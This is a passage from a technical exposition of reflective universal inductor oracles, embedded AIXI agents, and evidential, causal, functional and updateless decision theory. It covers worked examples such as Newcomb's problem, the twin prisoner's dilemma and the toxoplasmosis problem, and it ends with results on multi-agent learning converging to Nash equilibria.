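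Meulemans and colleagues give them access through the oracle. A query consists of a bit $b$, a threshold $p$ and a history $h$, and the question is whether $\rho_{\tau}(b \mid h)$ is greater than $p$. The oracle $\tau$ is a RUI oracle if it always answers "yes" when the probability is above $p$ and "no" when it is below. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random. The mixture $\rho_{\tau}$ is then the reflective universal inductor.

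A machine can find the predictor's probabilities by repeated halving, as with a reflective oracle, and it can compute in advance how many queries this will take. For example, the procedure that Meulemans and colleagues describe takes 18 queries per bit, or 144 in all, to find the probability of an 8-bit percept to within 0.01. This number is the same for every history, so the machine can set $N$ high enough before it begins.

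### Why the number of calls needs a limit

The definition is circular. The oracle's answers affect what the machines write, the machines' output determines the mixture, and the mixture determines the correct answers, so giving an answer can make it wrong.

The oracle can resolve simple cases by answering at random. Suppose a contrarian machine has a weight of 0.5, and the other machines contribute 0.2 to the probability that the first bit is 1, whatever the oracle answers. The contrarian queries the oracle on whether the predictor gives a first bit of 1 a probability above 0.5, then writes 1 if the answer is "no" and 0 if it is "yes". If the oracle answers "no" with probability 0.6, the predictor's probability is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. This equals the threshold, so the oracle may answer at random.

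With unlimited calls, there may be no consistent oracle. Suppose the contrarian instead tries the thresholds 0.5 − 1/3, 0.5 − 1/4, 0.5 − 1/5 and so on, and writes 1 at the first "no". If the predictor's probability of a 1 were at least 0.5, every answer would be "yes" and the machine would never write anything, so the probability would be only 0.2. If it were below 0.5, the thresholds would eventually exceed it, the answer would be "no", and the machine would be certain to write 1, so the probability would be 0.7. Both cases are contradictory, and random answers do not help because the machine never uses the threshold 0.5. The argument still holds if the other machines' contribution changes slightly, so it also works for priors that give every machine some weight.

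Meulemans and colleagues describe the limit on calls as a technical requirement, but this example shows that their existence theorem, which covers every lower semicomputable universal prior, would be false without it. If the contrarian has to stop after the threshold 0.49, a solution exists again. In that solution, the predictor's probability is 0.49, and the oracle answers the last query "no" with probability 0.58.

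### The existence proof

The proof uses the same fixed-point argument as the proof for reflective oracles, but its second table lists the predictor's probabilities instead of each program's. The revised probabilities must equal the mixture's probabilities when its machines receive the old answers. The argument works only if these probabilities change continuously with the oracle's answers.

Unlimited calls can break this continuity. Meulemans and colleagues consider a machine that makes one new query after another and writes a bit at the first "yes". Suppose the oracle answers "yes" with probability $1/n$ to each of the first $n$ queries and never afterwards. The machine then writes the bit with probability

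$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)^n$$

which approaches 63% as $n$ grows. Meanwhile the probability of a "yes" to any particular query goes to zero. In the limit the oracle always answers "no", and the machine never writes the bit. Its output probability therefore jumps from 63% to zero. If the machine had to stop after ten calls, the probability would be at most $10/n$, which goes to zero without a jump.

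The general argument discards unlikely computations. What a machine does before its first call does not depend on the oracle, so finitely many possible beginnings account for nearly all the probability. After each beginning, the machine makes at most $N$ calls to produce the next bit. An oracle that flips a fair coin gives any particular series of $N$ answers probability $2^{-N}$, so no other oracle can make a computation more than $2^N$ times as likely. Long computations that are rare enough with the coin-flipping oracle are therefore rare with every oracle. Up to an arbitrarily small error, the output probability depends on only finitely many queries and changes continuously with the probabilities of the oracle's answers to them. The proof repeats this argument for each output bit.

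The limit can be random. For example, a machine may flip a coin until it gets heads and set $N = 4^i$, where $i$ is the number of flips. The average value of $N$ is then infinite, but the proof still works because the machine chooses $N$ before its first call.

The theorem guarantees at least one RUI oracle for every lower semicomputable universal prior. Meulemans and colleagues do not know whether the corresponding predictor is unique. If it is not, two agents with the same prior could still start with different predictions unless they also share an oracle.

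### What the RUI gains and gives up

A reflective oracle exists even when machines can call it without limit, because it can assign outputs to programs that never halt. If the machine in the previous example never receives a "yes", a reflective oracle may still assign a 63% probability to its writing the bit, which removes the jump. The RUI does not assign such outputs and limits the machines' calls instead, which leads to both its main advantage and its main drawback.

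| | Reflective oracle | RUI oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a query | The next output of any program | The next bit according to one mixture |
| Probability lost when a program gets stuck | The oracle assigns it to possible outputs | It stays out of the mixture |
| Priors | Agents can have different ones | All agents share one |
| Oracle calls | No limit | Each machine sets a limit before every output bit |
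| Planning | Exact, over an endless future | Approximate, over finitely many steps |

A program that loops forever contributes nothing to the RUI's prediction of the next bit, however short the program is, which is why Meulemans and colleagues consider the RUI closer in spirit to Solomonoff induction. They acknowledge that if the true universe is computable, a mixture built with a reflective oracle has the same kind of bound on its total prediction loss. The RUI's advantage is mainly that its prior keeps its intended meaning.

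Joint AIXI's unnormalised predictor also leaves out the lost probability, and it can fail to learn the copying rule. The RUI probably avoids this failure. The hypothesis in Kusum's proof for reflective predictors requires the predictor's own probabilities for the actions. A machine with a RUI oracle can approximate these as closely as the proof requires, using a number of oracle calls that it can compute in advance. The RUI's class therefore also contains such a hypothesis, so the same argument should apply.

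The shared prior is a more serious restriction. A reflective oracle answers questions about every program, so an agent can combine the programs with any weights. A RUI oracle answers questions about only one mixture with one set of weights, so it does not supply the probabilities that an agent with a different prior would need. Assuming that all agents share a prior as well as an oracle may be reasonable for copies of a single system, but it is hard to defend for agents with different designers.

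Another benefit, according to Meulemans and colleagues, is that the oracle gives access only to a predictor. In machine learning, engineers can train an agent's predictor, whereas a device that answers questions about arbitrary programs has no obvious counterpart. Kusum has since constructed a similar predictor within the reflective-oracle framework. It contains enough information to compute every hypothesis it dominates, which a universal predictor need not do. The hypotheses computable from its predictions are exactly those of the reflective class, so it could replace the oracle as their source. It needs no limit on calls, but its class still includes the arbitrary contributions of programs that never halt. Meulemans and colleagues leave combining the advantages of both frameworks to future work.

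### The embedded AIXI agents

An embedded AIXI agent plans with one of these mixtures over universes. It learns from its own actions as well as its percepts, and it treats the action it is considering as evidence. The available versions depend on the oracle:

- With a reflective oracle, the agent can plan over the endless future, or plan a fixed number of steps and rely on its self-model after that.
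- With a RUI oracle, the agent plans $k_t$ steps ahead at time $t$ and accepts an action whose estimated value may be up to $\varepsilon_t$ below the best. A program must be able to compute both numbers, and $\varepsilon_t$ must be greater than zero.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that a program with access to the reflective oracle can carry out the agent's policy exactly. The program estimates values and settles ties as the optimal policies of the reflective class do, but it chooses the action's code one bit at a time. If the actions 00, 01, 10 and 11 have values of 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, the program first compares the best value available after a 0, which is 0.9, with the best after a 1, which is 0.6. It picks 0, then compares 0.2 with 0.9 and picks 1.

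This method does not work for the RUI, because an exact comparison could require infinitely many calls. The agent instead estimates each value to within $\varepsilon_t/2$ and takes the action with the highest estimate. That action's true value is at most $\varepsilon_t$ below the best. The number of calls has an upper limit that depends only on $k_t$, $\varepsilon_t$ and the numbers of actions and percepts, so the agent can compute the limit before its first call.

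The limit can still be enormous. Even when the agent plans only one step ahead, it must estimate the rewards that its self-model leads it to expect later. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_t = 0.01$, the procedure in the proof follows possible futures for 597 steps beyond the present one. With two actions and two percepts, the number of such futures has 360 digits.

Both theorems also place the agents inside their own hypothesis class. If one or more agents act in an environment that a program with the same oracle can generate, the resulting universe belongs to the class. In the RUI version, the environment's program must also obey the limit on calls. One machine constructs this universe by running the agents and the environment in turn and passing actions and percepts between them. It stores all their histories but outputs only one agent's actions and percepts, which form that agent's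 personal universe. The agents may have different sets of actions and percepts.

Each agent's beliefs therefore contain a grain of truth about a universe that includes both the agent and others like it. Its predictions of its own actions and percepts converge to the truth as the history grows, even while the other agents are still learning. This solves problems 1 and 2 for agents that share an oracle and, if they use the RUI, a prior as well. It does not ensure that the agents plan well, because that also depends on the planning horizon, as the counterexample to fixed horizons showed.

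### Six requirements for a theory

Meulemans and colleagues also set out what they expect of a Bayesian theory of embedded universal intelligence. The theory has to supply a class of policies, a class of environments for one or more agents, and a class of universes with a prior. In the version for several agents, these must meet six requirements:

1. The policies include every computable policy.
2. The environments include every computable environment, for any number of agents.
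3. The universes include every computable universe.
4. When an agent follows a policy from the class in a single-agent environment from the class, the result is a universe in the class.
5. When some agents in an environment follow policies from the class, the environment that the remaining agents face is also in the class.
6. The policies include an agent that plans, in one of the ways MUPI defines, with a mixture over the class of universes.

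Some of these requirements are easy to meet at the expense of others. For example, if the class of universes contains all lower semicomputable ones, adding Joint AIXI to the class of policies would satisfy requirement 6 but might violate requirement 4.

To meet all six requirements, Meulemans and colleagues represent policies, environments and universes as machines with the same RUI oracle. These include every computable policy, environment and universe, because a machine can ignore the oracle. A machine that passes actions and percepts between a policy and an environment combines them into a universe. The RUI agents satisfy requirement 6 only approximately, but as closely as desired. A reflective oracle makes it possible to satisfy the requirement exactly.

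Meulemans and colleagues state the requirements informally and omit the technical details for requirements 4 and 5. With a RUI oracle, requirement 5 may be harder to meet than they suggest. In their scheme, an environment is a machine that reads the history of the remaining agents and produces their next percepts. If the other agents' actions are hidden, this machine has to infer them. It could simulate those agents repeatedly until a simulation matches the history, but it could not limit the number of attempts or oracle calls in advance. The grain of truth does not depend on this step, because a machine that runs every agent from the start has a record of their actions.

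Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the list leaves out much of embedded agency. They aim to formalise some of the aspects that Demski and Garrabrant describe and on which AIXI and Joint AIXI fail. Their example of an omission is a change to an agent's policy, made by either the agent itself or the environment.

The six requirements omit other problems that the survey covers. Demski and Garrabrant want an agent's models to fit inside the world they describe, but none of the requirements limits the agent's size or computation, and embedded AIXI relies on an oracle that no computer can fully implement. The requirements also do not cover agents whose parts pursue their own aims. A universe in MUPI generates the agent's actions, but it outputs only a sequence of actions and percepts, and the requirements do not make a hypothesis describe the physical machine that chooses those actions.

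## Choosing by treating one's own action as evidence

An embedded AIXI agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent's own actions. To choose an action, it needs to predict what would follow each option. Meulemans and colleagues have the agent predict by conditioning, which means treating each action it considers as evidence about which universe it is in. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Philosophers call this rule evidential decision theory and have long disagreed about it.

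### From a mixture of universes to a choice

At every step the agent updates the weights of its universes twice, once on its action and once on the percept that follows. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter studied, does the same with Solomonoff's class of universes. The mixture $\rho$ consists of a self-model, $\rho(a_t \mid h_{<t})$, which predicts the agent's next action, and an environment model, $\rho(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$, which predicts the percept after that action using weights already updated on the action.

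To find its best policy, the agent removes the self-model from the mixture and puts a candidate policy $\pi$ in its place:

$$\rho^{\pi}(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\, \rho(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k)$$

An embedded best response is a policy that maximises the value of $\rho^{\pi}$ after every history. The agent therefore plans as AIXI does, but with a different environment model. This calculation does not use the self-model, except in agents that plan only a fixed number of steps, which use it for everything beyond those steps.

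A dualistic agent could imitate this behaviour exactly if its only hypothesis were $\rho(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the imitator would be certain about its environment, while the embedded agent would still be unsure which of many universes it lives in. The two would behave differently if they explored by Thompson sampling, because the imitator would have only one hypothesis to sample.

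The environment model is undefined after any action that the mixture gives probability zero, because conditioning on that action would mean dividing by zero. Demski and Garrabrant described this in the five-and-ten problem, where an agent certain to take the five-dollar bill cannot evaluate taking the ten. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every history and every next action must have positive probability. Including one universe in the mixture that produces actions and percepts at random is enough.

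The requirement makes the calculation possible but does not guarantee a sensible result. If the agent is 99.9% sure that it will take the five dollars, the universes that make up the other 0.1% determine what it expects from taking the ten. It will take the ten if most of those universes contain an agent that takes ten dollars and keeps them, but the five if most contain a malfunctioning agent that drops the money, so the answer to the five-and-ten problem depends on the prior.

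### Conditioning and intervening

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, compared the main ways in which an agent inside its world can evaluate actions. In their model, a hidden state $s$ may influence both the agent's action $a$ and the percept $e$. Evidential decision theory conditions on the action, while causal decision theory intervenes on it:

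$$P(e \mid a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, P(e \mid s, a), \qquad P(e \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_s P(s)\, P(e \mid s, a)$$

The symbol "do" means that something outside the model sets the action, so the action carries no information about the hidden state. The two rules differ only in the weights they give to $s$.

Newcomb's problem is the classic case in which evidential and causal agents disagree. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. A predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. A causal agent takes both, because the contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds a thousand dollars either way. In a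 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

With these sums, evidential choice favours taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is barely better than chance. Everitt and colleagues argue that such problems are common because, for example, employers predict how trustworthy their employees will be. Someone with access to an AI system's source code could predict its behaviour far better.

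An evidential agent that acts over many steps can condition on its next action alone, as MUPI does, or on the whole policy it intends to follow for the rest of its life. Everitt and colleagues found only one natural causal counterpart to these two versions. All their agents learn from actions they have already taken, but only the evidential ones also treat actions they are considering as evidence.

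Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for conditioning on the agent's own action. It allows forms of cooperation that causal decision theory rules out, and it suits current foundation models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions. The earlier reflective-oracle agents of Fallenstein and colleagues also treated other players as an ordinary part of the world, but they used causal decision theory.

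### The prisoner's dilemma against a possible copy

Two players, one of them the agent, play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent gives a weight of 0.6 to the hypothesis that the other player copies it, split evenly between a universe where both cooperate and one where both defect. It divides the remaining 0.4 equally among the four possible pairs of independent choices.

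| Agent | Other player | Weight from "copy" | Weight from "independent" | Total weight | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Defects | Defects | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Conditioning on cooperation leaves only the first two rows. The other player then cooperates with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the expected reward is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Conditioning on defection leaves the last two rows, and the expected reward is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. The agent cooperates because 2.4 is greater than 1.8.

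An agent that intervenes keeps the original weights, under which the other player cooperates with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does. Its expected payoff is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for cooperating and 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 for defecting, so it defects. It reasons that defecting gives a higher payoff whichever action the other player has chosen.

If the copy hypothesis has weight $\alpha$ and the rest of the table keeps its form, an agent that conditions on its own action cooperates when $\alpha$ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent has proof that its opponent is an exact copy, so $\alpha$ is 1 and the agent compares a reward of 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting.

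One player's choice does not influence the other's in any of these universes. The choices are connected only in the agent's beliefs, because its own choice is evidence about which universe it is in.

### Measuring functional similarity

Meulemans and colleagues call such connections functional similarities and name two common origins. Agents may share a source, like AI systems built from the same base model or animals with the same genes, or they may have separately arrived at similar solutions to similar problems.

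To measure the connection, split each universe $\lambda$ into a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$. Let $w(\pi)$ be the total prior weight of all universes with that policy, and $w(\nu)$ the total weight of all universes with that environment. The degree of functional similarity compares the weight of the combination with the product of these separate weights:

$$S(\lambda, w) = \log_2 \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\, w(\nu)}$$

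In the example, mutual cooperation has weight 0.4, while each player cooperates with a total weight of 0.5. The ratio is 0.4/0.25 = 1.6, and its logarithm is about 0.68 bits. Mutual defection has the same value. The two mixed outcomes have a ratio of 0.4, or about −1.32 bits. The average over all four, weighted by the prior, is about 0.28 bits. This average is the mutual information between policy and environment, the standard measure of how much one reveals about the other. (Strictly, the definition requires every universe to give every history a positive probability, so each player would need a tiny chance of slipping.)

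In the same example, similarity also helps prediction. The agent's mixture gives mutual cooperation a probability of 0.4, so the agent loses 1.32 bits if both players cooperate. A predictor with separate beliefs about the two players gives that outcome a probability of 0.25 and loses 2 bits. If the players choose differently, the agent loses 3.32 bits and the other predictor still loses 2. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, averaged over universes according to the prior, an agent with linked beliefs never predicts worse than one with separate beliefs. Averaging this way assumes that the prior is right about how often similar agents meet.

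Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that a large $S$ does not always change predictions, let alone choices. Suppose an agent who cooperates with probability 0.9 always meets an opponent who cooperates with probability 0.5. An agent who cooperates with probability 0.1 meets an opponent who cooperates with probability 0.2 half the time and one who cooperates with probability 0.8 the other half. If the two kinds of agent are equally likely, every universe has a functional similarity of exactly one bit. But the opponent's probability of cooperating is 0.5 after either action, so conditioning on the action and intervening on it give the same prediction.

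### Why a Solomonoff prior links policy and environment

The weight of 0.6 in the example was arbitrary. A Solomonoff prior leaves less room for choice, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that it always links policies with environments. For every universal machine, every way of encoding programs and every oracle, the similarity between a policy and an environment can be arbitrarily large. The theorem also holds for ordinary programs without an oracle.

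The proof uses the fact that a program can use the same component twice. Suppose a policy and an environment both depend on a complicated function that takes 1,000 bits to describe, and each needs another 50 bits of its own. Described separately, they take 2,100 bits. A program for the whole universe includes the function once and takes about 1,100. If weights fall as $2^{-\text{length}}$, then

$$S \approx K(\pi) + K(\nu) - K(\lambda) + \text{constant} \approx 1{,}000 \text{ bits} + \text{constant}$$

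where $K$ is the length of the shortest description. A longer function gives a larger similarity.

The full proof is harder because the weight of a universe sums contributions from every program that generates it, including programs that look nothing like the intended one. Meulemans and colleagues therefore use a family of universes that they call contrived. Every policy and every environment in this family uses the same function in a way that its behaviour reveals, so any short description of the policy must include the function. A second theorem extends the result to other program templates with shared components, as long as a program can recover each component's behaviour by running the finished policy or environment.

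The theorem establishes that strong links exist somewhere in the prior, but not how likely a particular opponent is to be the agent's copy. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours copies, since a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. But a simple opponent, such as one that always defects, may take no more bits to describe than the instruction "run the same program again". Simplicity alone therefore does not guarantee that the copy hypothesis reaches the 3/7 probability needed for cooperation.

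### Wyeth's parallel proposal

Wyeth had proposed a similar agent in July 2025. Self-reflective AIXI uses a reflective oracle to learn one mixture $\xi$ over actions and percepts, and it chooses the action with the best expected future given that action:

$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[ \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{i} r_i \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\, a \Big]$$

The agent plans one step ahead and uses $\xi$ to predict its own later actions, so it does not have to assume it will control them. It closely resembles MUPI's one-step planner. In a forum discussion, Wyeth and Meulemans et al. said they had independently arrived at the idea of a joint mixture with a grain of truth.

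Wyeth shows that joint and separate mixtures agree up to a constant factor when they use a reflective oracle. They agree because the separate mixtures' hypotheses include the joint mixture's predictions of actions and percepts. This result also limits what the theorem about Solomonoff priors can mean for prediction. In the example with the shared function, linked beliefs can reduce total prediction loss by at most a constant, however long the function is. Wyeth concludes that the choice between joint and separate beliefs is essentially an inductive bias, since either agent can learn what the other assumes at the start.

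A constant factor can still change an agent's choice. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the joint weights are 1.6 or 0.4 times the products of the separate weights, which is enough to make the agent cooperate instead of defect.

Wyeth also wanted the agent to behave like AIXI whenever the world is separate from it. He offered a theorem that, in deterministic environments, the agent's behaviour is close to optimal if it is sufficiently confident that it lives in the true environment and follows its own policy. He later added a note that the proof fails and that the theorem is probably false as stated, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not take, as Self-AIXI does in the two-move game. His post illustrates the same danger with an example he credits to the pseudonymous Diffractor, in which an excellent swimmer stays on an island for fear of deciding to sink after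 jumping in.

He leaves open what the agent would do after reading its own source code. Every finite history has positive probability, so the calculation remains defined, but the probabilities of some actions may become extremely small.

### A parasite, a copy and self-knowledge

Evidential choice looks worse in what Everitt and colleagues call the toxoplasmosis problem. A parasite makes people fond of cats and also makes them ill. Petting a kitten is pleasant and does not cause infection. Suppose that 10% of people have the parasite, and that 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people pet the kitten. Petting has a utility of 1, and having the parasite has a utility of −10.

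Conditioning on petting the kitten raises the probability of infection to about 31%, and conditioning on refraining lowers it to about 3%. An evidential agent therefore values petting at about −2.1 and refraining at −0.3, so it leaves the kitten alone, even though this does not improve its health. A causal agent uses 10% in both cases. It values petting at 0 and refraining at −1, so it pets the kitten.

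In a general reply to such criticism, Meulemans and colleagues argue that intervention is the right model for an agent that acts on a system from outside, where its action can break the system's usual patterns. An embedded agent's deliberation is part of the universe, so its choice is not an outside intervention, and the agent predicts less accurately if it ignores what that choice reveals.

The argument is persuasive when the agent's deliberation itself provides the evidence, as it does with a copy, but it is weaker for the parasite. The figures of 80% and 20% describe people who mostly did not deliberate in this way. If every evidential agent refuses the kitten whether or not it is infected, an agent's refusal is no evidence about its infection. MUPI's planning rule also replaces the self-model with another policy, but keeps percept predictions that depend on how the self-model's hypotheses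 predicted the agent would act. Until the self-model has learned how the agent chooses, those percept predictions can be wrong about what an action is evidence for.

The "tickle" defence, a traditional defence of evidential choice, appeals to self-knowledge. If the parasite acts only through an urge to pet the kitten, and the agent has already noticed the urge, then petting adds no further evidence of infection, so the agent can pet the kitten. Critics have used models of deliberation to argue that this defence fails. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger replies that it works for some deliberative processes, given an adequate understanding of rational deliberation, though he calls his proposal modest.

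If the defence worked, it would be a problem for MUPI, because evidential decision theory would then agree with causal decision theory and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The same kind of self-knowledge can also end cooperation between copies. Suppose an agent knows for certain that it and its twin follow the same policy, which cooperates with probability 0.99 using independent coin flips. The agent would then see its own defection as a random slip that gives no evidence about what the twin does. Defecting would have an expected value of 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96, compared with 2.97 for cooperating.

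An agent keeps cooperating with its twin only if it would treat its own defection as evidence about the policy itself. Meulemans and colleagues give an example in which an agent believes that both players cooperate with probability $1-\epsilon$ and both defect with probability $\epsilon$. However small $\epsilon$ becomes, defecting still implies that the twin defects, so the agent cooperates. If the agent instead assigned probability $\epsilon$ to the outcome in which it defects and its twin cooperates, it would expect a payoff of 5 from defecting. It would therefore defect, even though its beliefs about what will happen are almost the same as the first agent's.

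### Locked in by bad news

An agent's beliefs about actions it never takes can also keep it from taking them. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for every environment and every deterministic policy, however low its reward, there are beliefs that make the policy a best response, and experience never contradicts them. The beliefs need to be right only about what happens when the agent follows that policy.

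An embedded agent can get stuck choosing the less rewarding action. Suppose staying at home earns 0.5 per step and going out would earn 0.9. The agent gives 0.99 weight to a universe with these rewards in which it always stays at home. It spreads the other 0.01 over a series of other universes. In universe $t$, the agent first goes out at step $t$, and all rewards end at that step whatever it does.

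At step $t$, going out would rule out the first universe, where the agent never goes out, and every universe in the series except universe $t$, where the rewards are about to end. The agent therefore expects no reward from going out, and stays at home. Staying at home rules out universe $t$, but at the next step universe $t+1$ gives the agent the same reason to stay. The weight of the first universe rises towards one, and its predictions are correct at every step. A causal agent with the same beliefs would keep the weight of 0.99 while considering the action, and would go out at once.

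The proof also covers dualistic agents, which can become trapped if they believe that leaving home causes a disaster. Embedded agents can become trapped in a second way, by avoiding an action because taking it would be evidence of a bad outcome, even if it would not cause one. The result allows any beliefs, so it does not show how often a reasonable prior would lead to such a trap. Thompson sampling helps dualistic agents escape, but random exploration can also disable the agent. Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting Thompson sampling to embedded agents for future work.

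### What functional and updateless choice would add

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory, which is meant to make an agent cooperate with its copies and still pet the kitten. The agent asks what would happen if the function it computes had a given output wherever that function runs. Its twin runs the same function, so their outputs change together. The parasite does not run the function, so the agent's decision cannot affect the infection. But a deterministic function has only one output, so to consider a different one, the agent has to reason about what would be true if a mathematical fact were false. Nobody has satisfactorily defined such logical counterfactuals.

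Meulemans and colleagues say that MUPI captures some of the core intuitions of this theory without logical counterfactuals. They replace a false mathematical fact with uncertainty about which program the agent is. For deterministic universes, the value of an action to a one-step planner is

$$Q_{\rho}(h, a) = \sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda \mid h a)\, Q_{\lambda}(h, a)$$

A deterministic universe determines everything that happens in it, so each $Q_{\lambda}$ is already fixed. Considering an action only changes which universes remain possible, so the agent acts as if it were choosing the universe it lives in.

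For a twin whose policy is still uncertain, this gives the same answer as functional decision theory, and every term in the calculation is defined. But unlike an agent using functional decision theory, MUPI responds to any correlation, including the one with the parasite, unless its history already explains the correlation away. It can also stop cooperating once it knows its own policy too well, whereas a functional agent would still reason that its twin's output must match its own. The claim holds for some of the theory's best-known examples, and it depends on the agent being uncertain about itself in the right way.

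MUPI agents also differ from updateless agents in how they use observations. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. After tails, it pays the agent 10,000 dollars if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars. But once a MUPI agent has seen heads, it gives no weight to universes where the coin landed tails, so paying simply costs it 100 dollars. Conditioning on a whole future policy would not help, because that also starts from the history so far. An updateless agent pays, because it chooses its policy from its prior, before taking any observation into account.

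Commenters in the MUPI forum discussion noted this gap, and one described the framework as embedded evidential decision theory finally made rigorous. The gap matters for an agent that can foresee its own choices, because an agent that will respond to each observation separately may prefer, in advance, to replace its own decision rule. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* compares this to poker, where a player may gain by acting the same way whatever cards they hold. Updateless choice is the standard Bayesian remedy. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which several kinds of updateless agent would keep their properties over time.

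An updateless agent keeps making sacrifices for possibilities that its prior took seriously, even after it learns that they did not happen. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* calls this an acausal tax and argues that people who care only about the actual universe should not want such an agent unless its prior is close enough to their own beliefs. A MUPI agent whose mixture has a grain of truth depends much less on its prior, because its predictions converge to the truth along the path it takes, but the prior still influences what it predicts for actions it never tries.

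## What several such agents converge to

In a group of learning agents, each agent's surroundings keep changing as the others learn. If every agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, its predictions still converge to the truth, but that does not settle how the agents end up acting. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in a known repeated game come to play close to a Nash equilibrium. Later theorems cover games that the players do not know at first and agents that treat their own actions as evidence.

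### From learning to equilibrium in a known game

In Kalai and Lehrer's setting, players repeat a one-round game forever. Each player sees every past action and knows its own rewards. It holds separate beliefs about each opponent's policy, updates them by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to them. It does not need to know its opponents' rewards or assume that they act rationally.

As they learn, such players come close to a subjective Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs assign the right probabilities to everything that can happen in actual play. Players may still be wrong about what would follow an action that nobody takes.

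In a known game, agents with these false beliefs still play as they would in some Nash equilibrium. For example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Ann might cooperate only because she wrongly believes that Bob would answer a defection by defecting forever. If we replace Bob's policy with one that cooperates exactly as before but would punish her in this way, play stays the same and Ann's belief becomes true. After a similar change to Ann's policy, the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

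The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will approach. Permanent defection is an equilibrium, and if the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least one half, so is permanent cooperation backed by the threat of permanent punishment. A defector would get 3 once and 1 in every later round, a discounted average of $3 - 2\gamma$, compared with 2 for cooperating. The players' prior beliefs influence which outcome they reach, so patient dualistic agents can already learn to cooperate.

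Wyeth and colleagues apply the theorem to players who model every opponent with $\zeta$, the mixture that dominates all policies computable with a shared reflective oracle. If the rewards are computable, then with probability one these players eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future eventually choose heads about half the time, because they use the oracle to break ties.

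In this setting, the players reach equilibrium by learning and have no reason to start in it. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of someone playing rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who has usually chosen rock. A Bayesian would naturally choose paper, but in the game's only equilibrium, both players choose at random.

### Unknown games and Thompson sampling

In an unknown game, a player must also learn what rewards its actions bring, and it may not see what the other players do. The argument about Ann and Bob then fails, because if Ann falsely believes that defecting would make the game itself stop rewarding her, no change to Bob's policy can make her belief true. Kalai and Lehrer themselves pointed this out in 1995.

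Suppose the agent that earns 0.5 per step by staying at home now gives a weight of 0.99 to a hypothesis in which going out ends all rewards forever, and 0.01 to one in which going out earns 0.9 per step. It stays at home, where both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so the weights never change.

Thompson sampling makes the agent test the unlikely hypothesis too, because the agent draws hypotheses according to their current weights and acts on each for a while. The length of each stretch is the effective horizon, the number of steps after which only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total discounted weight remains:

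$$H(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \gamma^k \le \varepsilon\}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 69 steps for $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The agent lets $\varepsilon$ shrink towards zero, so the stretches grow longer. It has to keep the same hypothesis for a whole stretch because some plans bring a reward only after many steps. If a reward lies 50 steps down a road, an agent that drew a new hypothesis at every step would keep turning back.

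The agent at home draws the favourable hypothesis about once in 100 draws. If that hypothesis is true, the agent goes out, earns 0.9 and learns that the other hypothesis is false.

For a suitable prior, Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that for every environment $\mu$ in the class

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}\big[ V_{\mu}^{*}(h_{<t}) - V_{\mu}^{\pi}(h_{<t}) \big] \to 0$$

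Wyeth and colleagues use this single-agent result to prove one about groups. For each player, the game and the other players together form an environment. If the game and the other players are all programs with the same reflective oracle, that environment belongs to the player's class, and the player's expected shortfall goes to zero. A small expected shortfall makes a large one unlikely. For instance, if the expected shortfall is 0.001, the shortfall exceeds 0.05 with probability at most 2%. So for any margin, the probability that each player's policy is within that margin of a best response to the others tends to one.

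If the oracle is limit-computable, so are the players' policies. The guarantee is weaker than the one for known games in one respect, because it allows a player to keep running experiments that lower its reward forever, as long as they become rare enough.

### The price of exploration

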